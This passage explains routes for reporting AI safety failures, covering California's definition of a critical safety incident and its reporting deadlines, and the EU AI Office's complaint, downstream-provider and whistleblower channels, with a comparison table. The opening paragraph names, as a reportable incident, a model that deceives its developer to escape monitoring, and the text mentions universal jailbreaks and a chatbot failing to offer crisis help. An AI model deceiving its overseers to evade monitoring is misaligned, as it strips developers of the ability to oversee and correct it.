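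Few safety failures meet the legal definition. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident of certain kinds. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm doesn't qualify, however dangerous it is, and neither does the missing crisis help.

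The public's reports also have a weaker status than the companies' own. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. CalMatters (2025) reports that people can't obtain the reports through public records requests, though starting in 2027 the office will publish a report on the incidents reported to it.

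The European Union's AI Office accepts complaints from a much wider group. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, any person or organization with grounds to believe someone has broken the AI Act can complain, even without a professional connection to the company. The complaint must concern a system that the AI Office supervises directly. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists two main types. The first is systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app. The second is systems built into very large online platforms or search engines.

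A harmful answer isn't automatically a breach of the AI Act, so the reporter has to explain which duty the company broke. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. These articles set out the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks from the most advanced ones. An ordinary user can therefore use the tool to complain about a chatbot but not about its developer's failure to manage the risks of the model behind it, which is a serious gap for someone reporting a universal jailbreak.

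Two other European routes cover part of that gap, though independent researchers usually qualify for neither. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* is for companies that build systems on another company's model and believe the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees.

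| Route | Who can use it | Suitable reports | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone | AI flaws, especially those that affect several vendors | Staff review the report and may coordinate disclosure |
| California's portal | Any member of the public, or a developer | Critical safety incidents | The office may review a public report and keeps it confidential |
| EU complaint tool | Any person or organization that gives its name | Alleged breaches by AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, except of Articles 53 to 55 | The complainant gets a reference number and hears if the case is outside the office's remit |
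| EU downstream channel | Named companies building on another provider's model | Alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | The company gets a reference number |
| EU whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider, anonymously if they wish | Harmful practices and other alleged breaches | The person can follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox |

Confidential treatment doesn't always hide a complainant's identity from the company it complains about. PPC Land reports that, in the downstream channel, that company can access the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data for 10 years after closing the file. A business that depends on the provider should consider this before filing a complaint.

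A European user could try reporting the crisis-help failure through the complaint tool if they can identify a relevant duty under the AI Act. If the user consents, the AI Office may refer the case to a national authority, including one that protects fundamental rights. The user still needs a reply from the provider, because the Commission sets no public deadline for a decision and the chatbot may keep failing people while officials work out who is responsible.
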